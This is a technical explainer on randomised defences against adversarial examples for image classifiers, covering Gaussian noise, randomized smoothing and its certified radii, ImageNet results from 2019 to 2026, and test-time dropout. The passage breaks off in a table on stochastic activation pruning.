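# Randomised defences that make an image classifier's labels random: Gaussian noise, test-time dropout, and random cropping, resizing and compression

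## What a randomised classifier is, and who attacks it

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "king penguin" or "chihuahua". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, and they are ordinarily deterministic, meaning that the same image always gets the same label. A randomised defence is meant to make a classifier harder to fool by drawing fresh random values on every query. It might use them to add Gaussian noise to the image, drop some of the network's units, or crop, resize and compress the image. The label can then change from one query to the next even if the image does not.

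### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person would still put it in its original class, but the classifier now gives it a different label. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a typical example in which the image network VGG correctly labels a photograph as a king penguin but labels an identical-looking copy as a chihuahua. Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists adversarial examples against spam filters from 2004 and dates the discovery of an effective gradient-based method for finding them to 2013.

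Let x be an image with true label y, and let δ be the change the attacker adds. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if the size of δ is below a limit ε and the classifier returns a label other than y. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if the classifier must return one particular wrong label.

Two measures of perturbation size are common in this literature. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(Σδᵢ²), and the l-infinity norm is the largest single change, max|δᵢ|. Two perturbations with the same l2 size can have very different l-infinity sizes, so a robustness figure means little unless the norm is given. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colours). On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every number by 0.01 gives an l-infinity size of 0.01 and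 an l2 size of about 0.55. Changing just one number by 0.55 gives a size of 0.55 on both measures.

Attackers differ in what they can see:

- A white-box attacker sees the whole system, including the network's weights, and can therefore compute gradients.
- A score-based attacker sees the score of every class for each image sent to the classifier, and nothing of the network's insides.
- A decision-based attacker, also called a hard-label attacker, sees only the label that comes back.

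A white-box attacker also knows how the defence works. If the defence is randomised, the attacker knows how the system generates its random values but not which values it will use for the next query.

A score-based attacker can't see the gradient but can estimate it. The attacker usually picks a random direction u, takes a tiny step μ along it, and computes (J(x + μu) − J(x))/μ · u, where J is the margin by which the true class leads the runner-up. Averaging over many directions gives a usable estimate. An attacker who sees only labels can't measure this margin and needs more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports dozens of queries for the strongest score-based attacks and thousands for decision-based ones. The gap may be narrower, since NIST describes recent black-box methods as typically needing fewer than 1,000 queries.

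### A label as a random draw

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, describe a randomised classifier as an algorithm that runs on freshly sampled randomness. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, a paper on attacking such systems, define the same object by its outputs alone, which has the advantage of covering every mechanism at once. A probabilistic classifier is a random function φ from images to the labels 1, …, K. For a fixed image x, the label φ(x) is a random variable with probabilities

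p_k(x) = Pr[φ(x) = k], where p_1(x) + … + p_K(x) = 1,

and repeated queries at x are independent draws from these probabilities.

A server that stores its first answer to each image, or computes its random seed from the image, always returns the same label for that image. Its answers are not independent, so it is not a probabilistic classifier in this sense, however much noise it uses internally.

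Any probabilistic classifier can be described in terms of hidden scores. A neural network normally ends in K real numbers, called scores or logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by giving label k the probability e^(s_k) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all labels j. For any probabilistic classifier with label probabilities p_k(x), we can set s_k(x) = ln p_k(x), or minus infinity for a label that never appears. Each e^(s_k) then equals p_k and the sum is 1, so softmax returns the original probabilities. Querying the classifier is therefore always equivalent to sampling one label from the softmax of a score vector.

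These hidden scores generally differ from the scores of the base classifier, the deterministic network to which the defence adds randomness. Under Gaussian input noise, p_k(x) is the probability that the base classifier returns label k when noise is added to x, and the hidden score is the logarithm of that probability. An attacker who sees only labels can still estimate p_k(x) by querying x repeatedly and counting how often the label is k. The standard error after n queries is √(p(1 − p)/n), so for a probability of 0.7 it is about 0.046 after 100 queries and 0.0046 after 10,000.

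Suppose a photograph of a cat has label probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "fox" and 0.1 for "dog". (Hidden scores of ln 7, ln 2 and 0 produce these.) What a user receives depends on how the defence turns draws into an answer:

| Classifier | Rule | Answer for this image |
|---|---|---|
| Single-draw | Return the label from one draw | "Cat" on 70% of queries, "fox" on 20%, "dog" on 10% |
| Voted, n = 100 | Return the most common label in 100 draws | "Cat", with fewer than one exception in ten million queries |
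| Majority | The limit of the vote as n grows | "Cat", always |

On average, the 100 draws split 70, 20 and 10, and a standard tail bound gives the one-in-ten-million figure. Randomised smoothing, the best-known voted defence, votes over copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. Its original version used 100 draws, according to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Some voted classifiers instead average the base classifier's scores and return the label with the highest average. As the number of draws grows, their output settles on the label with the highest average score over all possible draws, which may not be the most common label.

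Voting is much less reliable when two labels have similar probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, a majority vote over 100 draws still returns the less likely label about 16% of the time, and if both are exactly 0.5, more draws don't help. Voting can also lower accuracy. If the animal in the photograph is really a fox, the single-draw classifier is right on one query in five, while the majority classifier is always wrong.

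Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat the majority classifier as the natural deterministic counterpart of a probabilistic one, because both have the same borders between classes. This distinguishes two possible effects of a randomised defence. It might move the majority classifier's border further from the images it protects, which would help even if the defence always returned the majority label. Or it might leave the border roughly where it was and only make answers near it unreliable, in which case the adversarial examples still exist but are harder to find.

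### Where random labels come from

A classifier's labels can be random even when nobody intended a defence. The simplest source is a noisy channel between the classifier and whoever queries it, which has probability ν of replacing the label with another chosen uniformly at random. With ten classes and ν = 5%, the original label arrives with probability 0.95 and each other label with probability about 0.006, regardless of the image. People who answer queries by hand and occasionally make mistakes have much the same effect.

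A service that spreads its traffic over several versions of a network will give inconsistent labels by accident. Sharad and colleagues describe an earlier defence that does this deliberately by choosing a network at random from a trained pool for each input.

When a classifier samples from its scores, it draws a label from the softmax probabilities instead of returning the most probable one. Designers always add this randomness deliberately, but usually for reasons unrelated to security, such as making a reinforcement learning agent explore. Dividing the scores by a temperature T before the softmax controls the amount of randomness. For the cat photograph, T = 0.5 changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero the classifier becomes deterministic. Given the equivalence with hidden scores, sampling can in principle imitate all the other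 mechanisms, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues include it among their test cases.

That leaves the randomised defences, which add randomness deliberately to protect the classifier. Unlike a channel's noise, theirs depends on the image. A little Gaussian noise will often change the label of an image close to a class border, but rarely that of an image deep inside its class.

A defence can randomise a classifier's scores without randomising its labels. Dashtbani and colleagues propose multiplying all the scores by a random factor, which changes every score that a score-based attacker reads but not the order of the classes, so the label stays the same. They say the defence is not effective against decision-based attacks.

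### What the defenders hoped for

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. The attacker compares the classifier's outputs for an image and a slightly altered copy, keeps whichever image has the output closer to a wrong label, and repeats. If the outputs also vary randomly, the difference between them may come from the defence's random draw rather than the attacker's change. Defenders hoped this would make the optimisation impossible.

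Adding random noise looks effective against score-based attacks. Suppose a small step changes the margin by 0.001, while the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each answer. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, fourteen times the change the attacker wants to measure. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, accordingly thought it easy to severely disrupt numerical gradient estimates by adding random elements such as dropout to the model.

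Xie and colleagues extended the argument to white-box attackers. They reasoned that iterative attacks produce perturbations that fit one exact network too closely, so randomly changing an image's size and position should spoil them. An attacker who knew about the defence would still not know which change would be applied, and fooling all of the more than 12,000 possible versions of an image at once seemed to require too much computation. They concluded: "Randomization at inference time makes the network much more robust to adversarial images". *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, from the same period, also attributes part of its defences' strength to their "inherent randomness".

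In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) randomly combined many individually weak transformations. They knew that earlier defences of this type had been broken, but argued that even against an omnipotent adversary, randomness offers "a decision process that the adversary can not trivially circumvent". Lucas and colleagues later quoted this claim and the one by Xie and colleagues to dispute them.

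A probabilistic classifier draws its answers independently from a fixed distribution, so an attacker can reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. In the example above, 200 repetitions of the pair of queries bring the noise down to the size of the signal. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing defences against query attacks have this weakness, because attackers can average the randomness away or use more queries. Random answers therefore increase the number of queries an attack needs, by an amount that depends on what each answer contains.

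### Why label-only attackers feel the randomness most

A white-box attacker can run a private copy of the defence, choose the random values, and compute a full gradient for each choice, with one number for every colour value in the image. Each gradient may be inaccurate but is still informative, and the attacker can average as many as computing time allows without sending a query. A score-based attacker gets less information, but a noisy score still has a magnitude, so a measured margin of 0.52 is only slightly misleading when the average is 0.50.

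A label has no magnitude, so each answer is effectively a yes or a no for an untargeted attacker, and a wrong answer looks the same as a right one. The attacker has to work close to the border between two labels, because elsewhere a small step doesn't change the answer. Errors are most common there, since the two labels are about equally likely. An ordinary decision-based attack that locates the border by repeatedly halving an interval can lose it after one wrong label.

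Brendel and colleagues also consider this kind of access the most realistic, because deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that changing the label on one query in 20 is enough to make leading label-only attacks fail, including the one that Brendel and colleagues had introduced. Brendel and colleagues had expected label-only attacks to cope better than others with "intrinsic stochasticity", but this was wrong for attacks designed around deterministic answers. The attacker's obvious response is to copy the voted classifier by repeating each query and taking the most common label. Near the border between two labels, this takes many queries. If the labels have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a hundred queries at a single point still give the wrong answer about one time in six.

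## Adding Gaussian noise to the input

The simplest randomised defence leaves the network alone and changes only what goes into it. For each query it draws a fresh random number for every colour value in the image, adds these numbers to the image, and passes the result to the base classifier. The random numbers are independent of one another and follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If f is the base classifier and ε the noise, the answer to a query at image x is

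f(x + ε), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The only setting is σ. With colour values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.25 typically moves each value by about a quarter of the full range, which makes a photograph look heavily grained. Some defences use much weaker noise, intended only to disrupt an attacker's queries, but this section covers strong noise, with σ mostly between 0.25 and 1.

The total noise is large, with an l2 size close to σ√d for an image with d colour values. At σ = 0.25 that is about 14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 97 for a 224 × 224 photograph from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, note that modern classifiers often score close to 0% against adversarial perturbations with an l2 size of only 0.5. With suitable training, a network can still classify most ImageNet photographs correctly under Gaussian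 noise nearly two hundred times that size, because the noise has a random direction, while an adversarial perturbation's direction is chosen to cause an error.

### How often one draw is wrong

Suppose the border between the true class and a neighbouring class is flat near x, and x lies at distance m from it, on the correct side. Let u be the unit vector pointing from x straight towards the border. The noise ε moves the image across the border only if its component in that direction, u·ε, exceeds m. All the other components move the image parallel to the border, which doesn't change the label.

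The component of Gaussian noise in any single direction is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. So

Pr[one draw is wrong] = Pr[u·ε > m] = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Noise with a total size of 97 therefore moves the image only about 0.25 towards the border or away from it, while an attacker can spend the whole perturbation on the one direction that matters.

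For σ = 0.25 the formula gives:

| Distance m to the border | m/σ | Chance that one draw is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 34.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

An adversarial example 0.25 past the border gets a wrong label on 84.1% of queries and the true label on the other 15.9%, the reverse of the rates for an image 0.25 inside it.

The labels are therefore most random near the border, where a decision-based attack operates. At a distance of 0.01 from the border, a draw is wrong 48.4% of the time. Identifying the correct side by majority vote with 95% reliability then takes about 2,700 queries, compared with one for a deterministic classifier. But the probability of the true label follows a smooth S-shaped curve along a line that crosses the border, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues build their attack on a curve of this kind.

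If the base classifier's border is flat, the two labels are equally likely at that border under noise, so the majority classifier has the same border. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves this for any two-class linear classifier and any σ. The noise makes labels near the border unreliable but doesn't move the border away from the image.

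When the border between classes isn't flat, noise can remove thin regions of the wrong class, but only for a classifier that votes over many noisy draws. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example, rescaled here to σ = 0.25. The wrong class occupies a band 0.3 wide, with the true class on both sides, and the base classifier is always wrong inside the band. Even at the centre, the noise carries the image out of the band on 55% of draws, so a large enough vote returns the true label everywhere. A single draw at the centre is still wrong 45% of the time.

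### Training on noisy images, and what it costs

A network trained only on ordinary photographs usually performs poorly on images with this much noise. In high dimensions, the l2 norm of Gaussian noise is nearly always close to σ√d. Cohen and colleagues explain that noisy images therefore hardly overlap with natural ones, so there is no reason to expect a network trained only on natural images to label noisy ones correctly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained with and without noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that certified accuracy was much lower for those trained without it.

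The usual remedy is to add fresh noise to every training image, with the same σ that the defence will use, and otherwise train as normal. The network learns to recognise what survives the noise, but the noise also destroys detail, and the accuracy on unaltered images (the clean accuracy) falls as σ rises. Cohen and colleagues measured it for their voted classifiers:

| σ | CIFAR-10, 110-layer network | ImageNet, 50-layer network |
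|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | – |
| 0.25 | 77% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 57% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 44% |

Classifiers can tolerate more noise in higher-resolution images. Shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 by averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so σ = 0.5 on the large image does about as much damage as σ = 0.125 on the small one.

These accuracies are for votes over many draws. A designer who wants to return single draws has to measure their accuracy separately, as the probability that a draw gives the true label, averaged over the test images.

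### Randomized smoothing: a vote that can abstain

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a vote, and guarantees that no change to the image within a certain radius will alter the result. Its forerunner was PixelDP, which Lecuyer and colleagues introduced in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy, developed for databases, is a formal guarantee that changing one record only slightly changes the probability of any output. PixelDP treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise limits how much a small change to the pixels can alter the output probabilities, then no such change can overturn a clear prediction. PixelDP produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but its guarantee was loose, meaning that the classifier was always more robust than the proof could show.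 Cohen and colleagues replaced the privacy argument with one that gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the label probabilities alone.

Their smoothed classifier g is the majority classifier under Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr[f(x + ε) = c].

No one can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so a working system has to estimate g(x) by voting. The prediction procedure is as follows:

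1. Draw n noisy copies of the image, classify each and count the labels.
2. Take the two highest counts, n_A and n_B.
3. Test whether a fair coin, tossed n_A + n_B times, could plausibly have given such an uneven split. If the p-value is at most α, return the label with the most votes. Otherwise abstain.

The probability of returning any label other than g(x) is then at most α. With 100 draws, two labels and α = 0.001, the vote has to be at least 67 to 33. The cat photograph from the previous section passes easily, with about 70 votes for "cat" and 20 for "fox", while the classifier abstains on a vote of 55 to 45.

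On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues found that the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because g misclassified most of the images on which the procedure abstained at 100 draws. A prediction with 100 draws took 0.15 seconds on their hardware.

Attackers can also try to make the system abstain. A perturbation that brings the two leading labels close to 50% each makes the system abstain on most queries, and it can be slightly smaller than the one needed to change g's label. Where an abstention causes problems, for instance because a person then has to look at the image, the designer should count it as a successful attack.

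### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability of the most likely label under noise, and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every perturbation with an l2 size below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ: it turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. If the cat photograph's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 came from noise with σ = 0.25, the radius would be 0.125 × (0.52 + 0.84) = 0.17. The theorem places no conditions on f, which may even be random itself. A designer can therefore clip, denoise or otherwise process the image after adding the noise without losing the certificate.

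The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and f gives the true label to a share p_A of it. An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. Since p_A is all we know about f, we have to allow for the worst classifier consistent with it. That classifier mislabels a share 1 − p_A of the original cloud, and its errors lie where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original, which makes the mislabelled share of the shifted cloud as large as possible.

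For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio of densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. The worst classifier therefore has a flat border at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, makes this step rigorous.) The perturbation brings the image closer to that border by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, so the true label keeps a probability of at least

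Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This bound is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula for R when p_B = 1 − p_A. With more than two labels, the same reasoning shows that the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and R is the value of ‖δ‖ at which the two bounds are equal.

The worst case is a flat border, so for a flat border the formula should give the true distance. In the earlier example with σ = 0.25 and m = 0.5, a draw is right with probability 0.977 and wrong with probability 0.023. The inverse normal CDF of these probabilities is 2 and −2, so R = 0.125 × 4 = 0.5, which equals m. For other borders the certificate can be far too conservative. At the centre of the band described above, p_A is 0.55 and R is only 0.03, although no perturbation of any size would change the majority label.

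In practice, p_A is estimated, and an estimate that is too high would give a false certificate. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues therefore uses a lower confidence bound on p_A. It first guesses the most likely label from a small sample, typically 100 draws. It then takes a fresh sample, typically 100,000 draws, counts how often that label appears, and computes the Clopper–Pearson lower bound from the count. This bound is exact for counts of this kind and lies above the true p_A with probability at most α. The procedure sets p_B to 1 minus the lower bound instead of estimating it separately, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(lower bound on p_A). If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

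Setting p_B this way reduces the radius only slightly when one runner-up gets nearly all the remaining votes, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical. In the cat example, where "dog" gets only some of them, the radius falls from 0.17 to 0.13.

The number of draws matters more for certification than for prediction. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, if 97.7% of the draws agree, 1,000 draws certify a radius of about 0.43 and 100,000 draws certify about 0.49, compared with a true value of 0.5. Even if all n draws agree, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), which limits the radius to about 1.5σ for 100 draws, 2.5σ for 1,000, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. At σ = 0.25, 100,000 draws therefore cannot certify a radius of 1.0 for any image. In practice, certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

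### One draw inside the certified radius

The certificate covers only the label that wins the vote. The label from a single draw can be wrong at any perturbation size, including zero.

The label probabilities do give a weaker guarantee for single draws. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives closed-form bounds. If a label has probability p at x, its probability at any image within l2 distance r lies between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). The lower bound is the expression from the proof above. In the example with p = 0.977 and σ = 0.25, the majority label is certified up to a radius of 0.5, but a single draw may be wrong on up to 16% of queries at r = 0.25, 34% at r = 0.4, and 48% at r = 0.49.

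Random labels help an attacker who can submit the same altered image repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. In the worst case at r = 0.25, five attempts give at least one wrong label 58% of the time. The designer of a single-draw classifier can still use the bound to guarantee, for example, that the true label keeps a probability of at least 84% against perturbations up to 0.25. But this guarantee covers only how often the label is correct, so it would be a mistake to quote R as the robustness of a single-draw classifier.

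### Certified accuracy on ImageNet, 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the voted classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 37% at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5. With σ = 1.0, they reached 19% at radius 2.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. (Their summary table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2.0, but 100,000 draws at that σ cannot certify a radius that large, and their full results show 0% for that combination.) They tested 500 images, and each took 110 seconds. No other certified defence worked on ImageNet at the time. By 2022, better ways of training on noise, such as training against attacks on the smoothed classifier, had raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 57%.

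The next large gain came from removing the noise before classifying the image. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues used one network to remove the noise and an ordinary pretrained classifier to label the result. The certificate still holds, because the theorem treats the two together as the base classifier. The classifier doesn't need retraining, so even someone outside an online image service can use the method to protect it. But the denoisers were too weak, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 33%.

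Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise at a range of strengths. Each strength corresponds to a step t in the model's schedule, and a coefficient α_t (unrelated to the α of the tests above) gives the fraction of the signal's variance left at that step. The method picks the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α_t to match the scale of the model's training inputs, and runs the model once to remove the noise.

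Generating a picture from scratch takes hundreds of such steps, but for this purpose one step was both faster and more accurate. Carlini and colleagues argue that extra steps reduce accuracy because each one adds new noise and can only destroy information about the original image. Diffusion models usually take colour values from −1 to 1, so the team had to halve its certified radii to compare them with earlier work on the 0-to-1 scale.

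With no training at all, they certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. The cost in clean accuracy remained. Their classifier scored 88.6% on its own, but 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% inside the defence at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. (Diffusion purification, a related defence, uses similar models without a certificate.)

Later work has mostly aimed to correct the denoiser's errors or reduce the computation it needs. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The classifier therefore receives slightly wrong images, and they get worse as σ grows. To make the classifier robust to this error, they fine-tune it on noise adjusted to make the error as harmful as possible.

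In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network to give a noisy image and its clean original the same internal representation, so that a single pass both denoises and classifies the image. On ImageNet they report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than that of diffusion-based methods, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

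In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) address how to choose the noise level σ. The best value increases with the radius to be certified and varies from image to image. Letting a network choose σ freely would create a weakness, because a perturbation could change the choice. They prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region, and they use a second smoothed classifier to certify that it is. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii.

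| Method | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2018 | 33% | 16% | – | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 44–67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| *Denoised Smoothing*, 2020 | 38–60% | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 60–83% | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 13% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 68–79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
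| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 61% | 48% | 34% | 17% | – |

Each column from 0.5 to 3.0 gives the certified accuracy at that l2 radius. Every row except the last uses the best σ for each radius, so no single system achieves all the figures in one of those rows. Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they used only 100 images, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

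The last row looks weak partly because it describes one system at all radii. Even so, Sun and colleagues' own fixed-σ baseline, with σ = 0.5, did better than their method on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, where its certified accuracy was 64%, 52% and 35%, though it fell to zero at 2.0. Their method outperforms earlier ways of varying σ at the three smaller radii, but a designer who knows which perturbation size matters would do better to fix σ for that size.

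Computing time is still a serious problem. On a fast graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify one small CIFAR-10 image by standard smoothing with 10,000 draws, and 23 seconds by their own method. Lin and colleagues avoid most of this computation by approximating the network as linear around the image and computing the distribution of its scores directly, which is up to 494 times faster on small devices. They then apply the usual confidence bound to draws from the approximation. The bound accounts for sampling error but not for any error in the approximation, so this is weaker evidence than a count of the network's own labels.

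*LipNeXt* (2026) instead uses deterministic networks, with up to billions of parameters, that limit how fast their outputs can change as the input changes. It objects to smoothing because each image needs many passes and because there is a small chance of a false certificate, which it considers unacceptable in security-critical uses. The first objection is sound, but the chance of a false certificate is easier to reduce than *LipNeXt* suggests. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the draws restores it.

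A more basic limit is that the certified perturbations are small. Within an l2 radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one colour value by its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each. But an attack that shifts every value in a 224 × 224 image by 4 levels, which a person would hardly notice, has an l2 size of about 6. None of these certificates covers it, because the largest radius in the table is half that size.

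## Dropping units of the network at test time

A designer can also put the randomness inside the network, rather than adding noise to the image. A neural network has layers of units, and each unit passes one number, its activation, to the next layer. Dropout sets each activation in a layer to zero with probability a, the dropout rate, and multiplies the surviving activations by 1/(1 − a) to keep each unit's average output the same. At a = 0.5, a unit with an activation of 3 outputs 0 half the time and 6 the other half.

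Dropout began as a training method that reduces overfitting by stopping units from depending too closely on one another. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but the defence leaves it on, so each query runs a different sub-network. A layer of 200 units has about 10⁶⁰ possible sub-networks.

An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether the randomness comes from the image or from inside the network. But dropout lacks the robustness certificate that Gaussian noise provides. The proof behind that certificate works because moving the image moves all its noisy copies by the same amount, and nothing similar holds for the sub-networks that dropout samples.

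### How far dropout moves the margin

The effect is easiest to calculate when dropout applies only to the last layer before the scores. Each score is then a weighted sum of activations, and so is the margin by which the true class leads a rival. Write the margin as c₁ + … + c_N, where c_i is the contribution of unit i, positive if it favours the true class. Dropout replaces c_i with 0 (probability a) or with c_i/(1 − a) (probability 1 − a). The mean is still c_i and the mean square is c_i²/(1 − a), so the variance is c_i²/(1 − a) − c_i², or c_i² × a/(1 − a). The units drop out independently, so their variances add up:

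variance of the margin = a/(1 − a) × (c₁² + … + c_N²).

Take 100 units that each contribute +0.1 or −0.1. The squares sum to 1, so the standard deviation is 1 at a = 0.5 and 0.5 at a = 0.2. With this many units the margin is roughly normally distributed, and the chance that one draw puts the rival ahead is Φ(−margin/standard deviation):

| Units for and against the true class | Margin | Wrong at a = 0.5 | Wrong at a = 0.2 |
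|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 2 | 2% | 0.003% |
| 52 and 48 | 0.4 | 34% | 21% |

Doubling every contribution doubles both the margin and its standard deviation, so it changes nothing in the table. But if 400 units produce the same margin of 2 with contributions of ±0.025, the standard deviation at a = 0.5 is 0.5, and the label almost never flips. A wider layer therefore needs a higher dropout rate to make the label equally random.

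The average margin equals the base classifier's margin at every dropout rate. If a defence of this kind averages the scores over many random draws, the randomness cancels out and the defence has the same adversarial examples as the base classifier.

### Where to drop units, how many, and in which network

Dropout in earlier layers also shifts the average, because later units aren't linear. Most units output zero whenever their inputs sum to a negative number. Suppose a unit receives +1 and −1 from two others, so it normally outputs 0. At a = 0.5, one draw in four keeps only the positive input, and the unit outputs 2. Its average output is therefore 0.5, and the layers after it receive values that didn't occur in training.

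A network trained without dropout tends to lose accuracy as the test-time dropout rate rises or as more layers drop units. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, give this as a reason for preferring their method, which they can add to a trained network with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Training with dropout recovers most of the accuracy lost to test-time dropout. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used dropout between two late layers of a CIFAR-10 network, both in training and at test time. Accuracy was 79.2% without dropout and 79.1%, 78.7% and 76.0% at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. But this training also removes much of the randomness, because the network learns to give the same answer whichever units are missing. Dhillon and colleagues suspected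 that this was why networks trained with dropout were no more robust than an ordinary one in their tests, even with dropout left on.

Some layers tolerate far more dropout than others. *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (2020) tuned three dropout layers one at a time and chose rates of 45%, 3% and 7.5%, which lowered clean accuracy from 98% to 96%. Accuracy under attack rose from 23% to 79%, but the attack took only one gradient step, which is a weak test of a randomised network.

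Dropping units only near the output also takes less computation when a system votes over several runs. The earlier layers are deterministic, so the system can run them once per image and repeat only the last few layers.

Many software libraries turn dropout on by putting the whole network into training mode. Normalisation layers then use statistics from all the images in a batch, so one image's label can unintentionally depend on the others. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) recommend keeping the normalisation layers fixed and enabling only the random parts.

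Some evidence suggests that randomness inside the network works less well than noise on the image. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) compared Gaussian noise on the image with noise on the network's weights and were surprised to find that the image noise worked better. They didn't test dropout. Their adversarial examples targeted the unprotected network, so the result applies mainly to attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

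### Stochastic activation pruning

The method of Dhillon and colleagues drops small activations more often than large ones. In each layer it works as follows:

1. Give unit j a probability p_j equal to its share of the layer's total activation, ignoring signs.
2. Draw r units with these probabilities, replacing each after it is drawn.
3. Set every unit that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each survivor by its chance of surviving, 1 − (1 − p_j)^r.

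With r = 100, a unit with 5% of the total activation survives 99.4% of the time, one with 1% survives 63% of the time, and one with 0.1% survives 9.5% of the time. Rarely dropping the most active units protects accuracy but limits the randomness. A unit that survives with probability q adds c²(1 − q)/q to the variance of the margin. For the unit with 5% of the activation, this is 0.006c², compared with c² under ordinary dropout at a = 0.5.

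The tests used a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network and averaged the output over several draws, so they describe a voted classifier. An iterative gradient attack, limited in l-infinity size, gave these accuracies:

| Largest change to any colour value, out of 255 | Ordinary network | Pruned network, attack computed on it | Pruned network, attack computed on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
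| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
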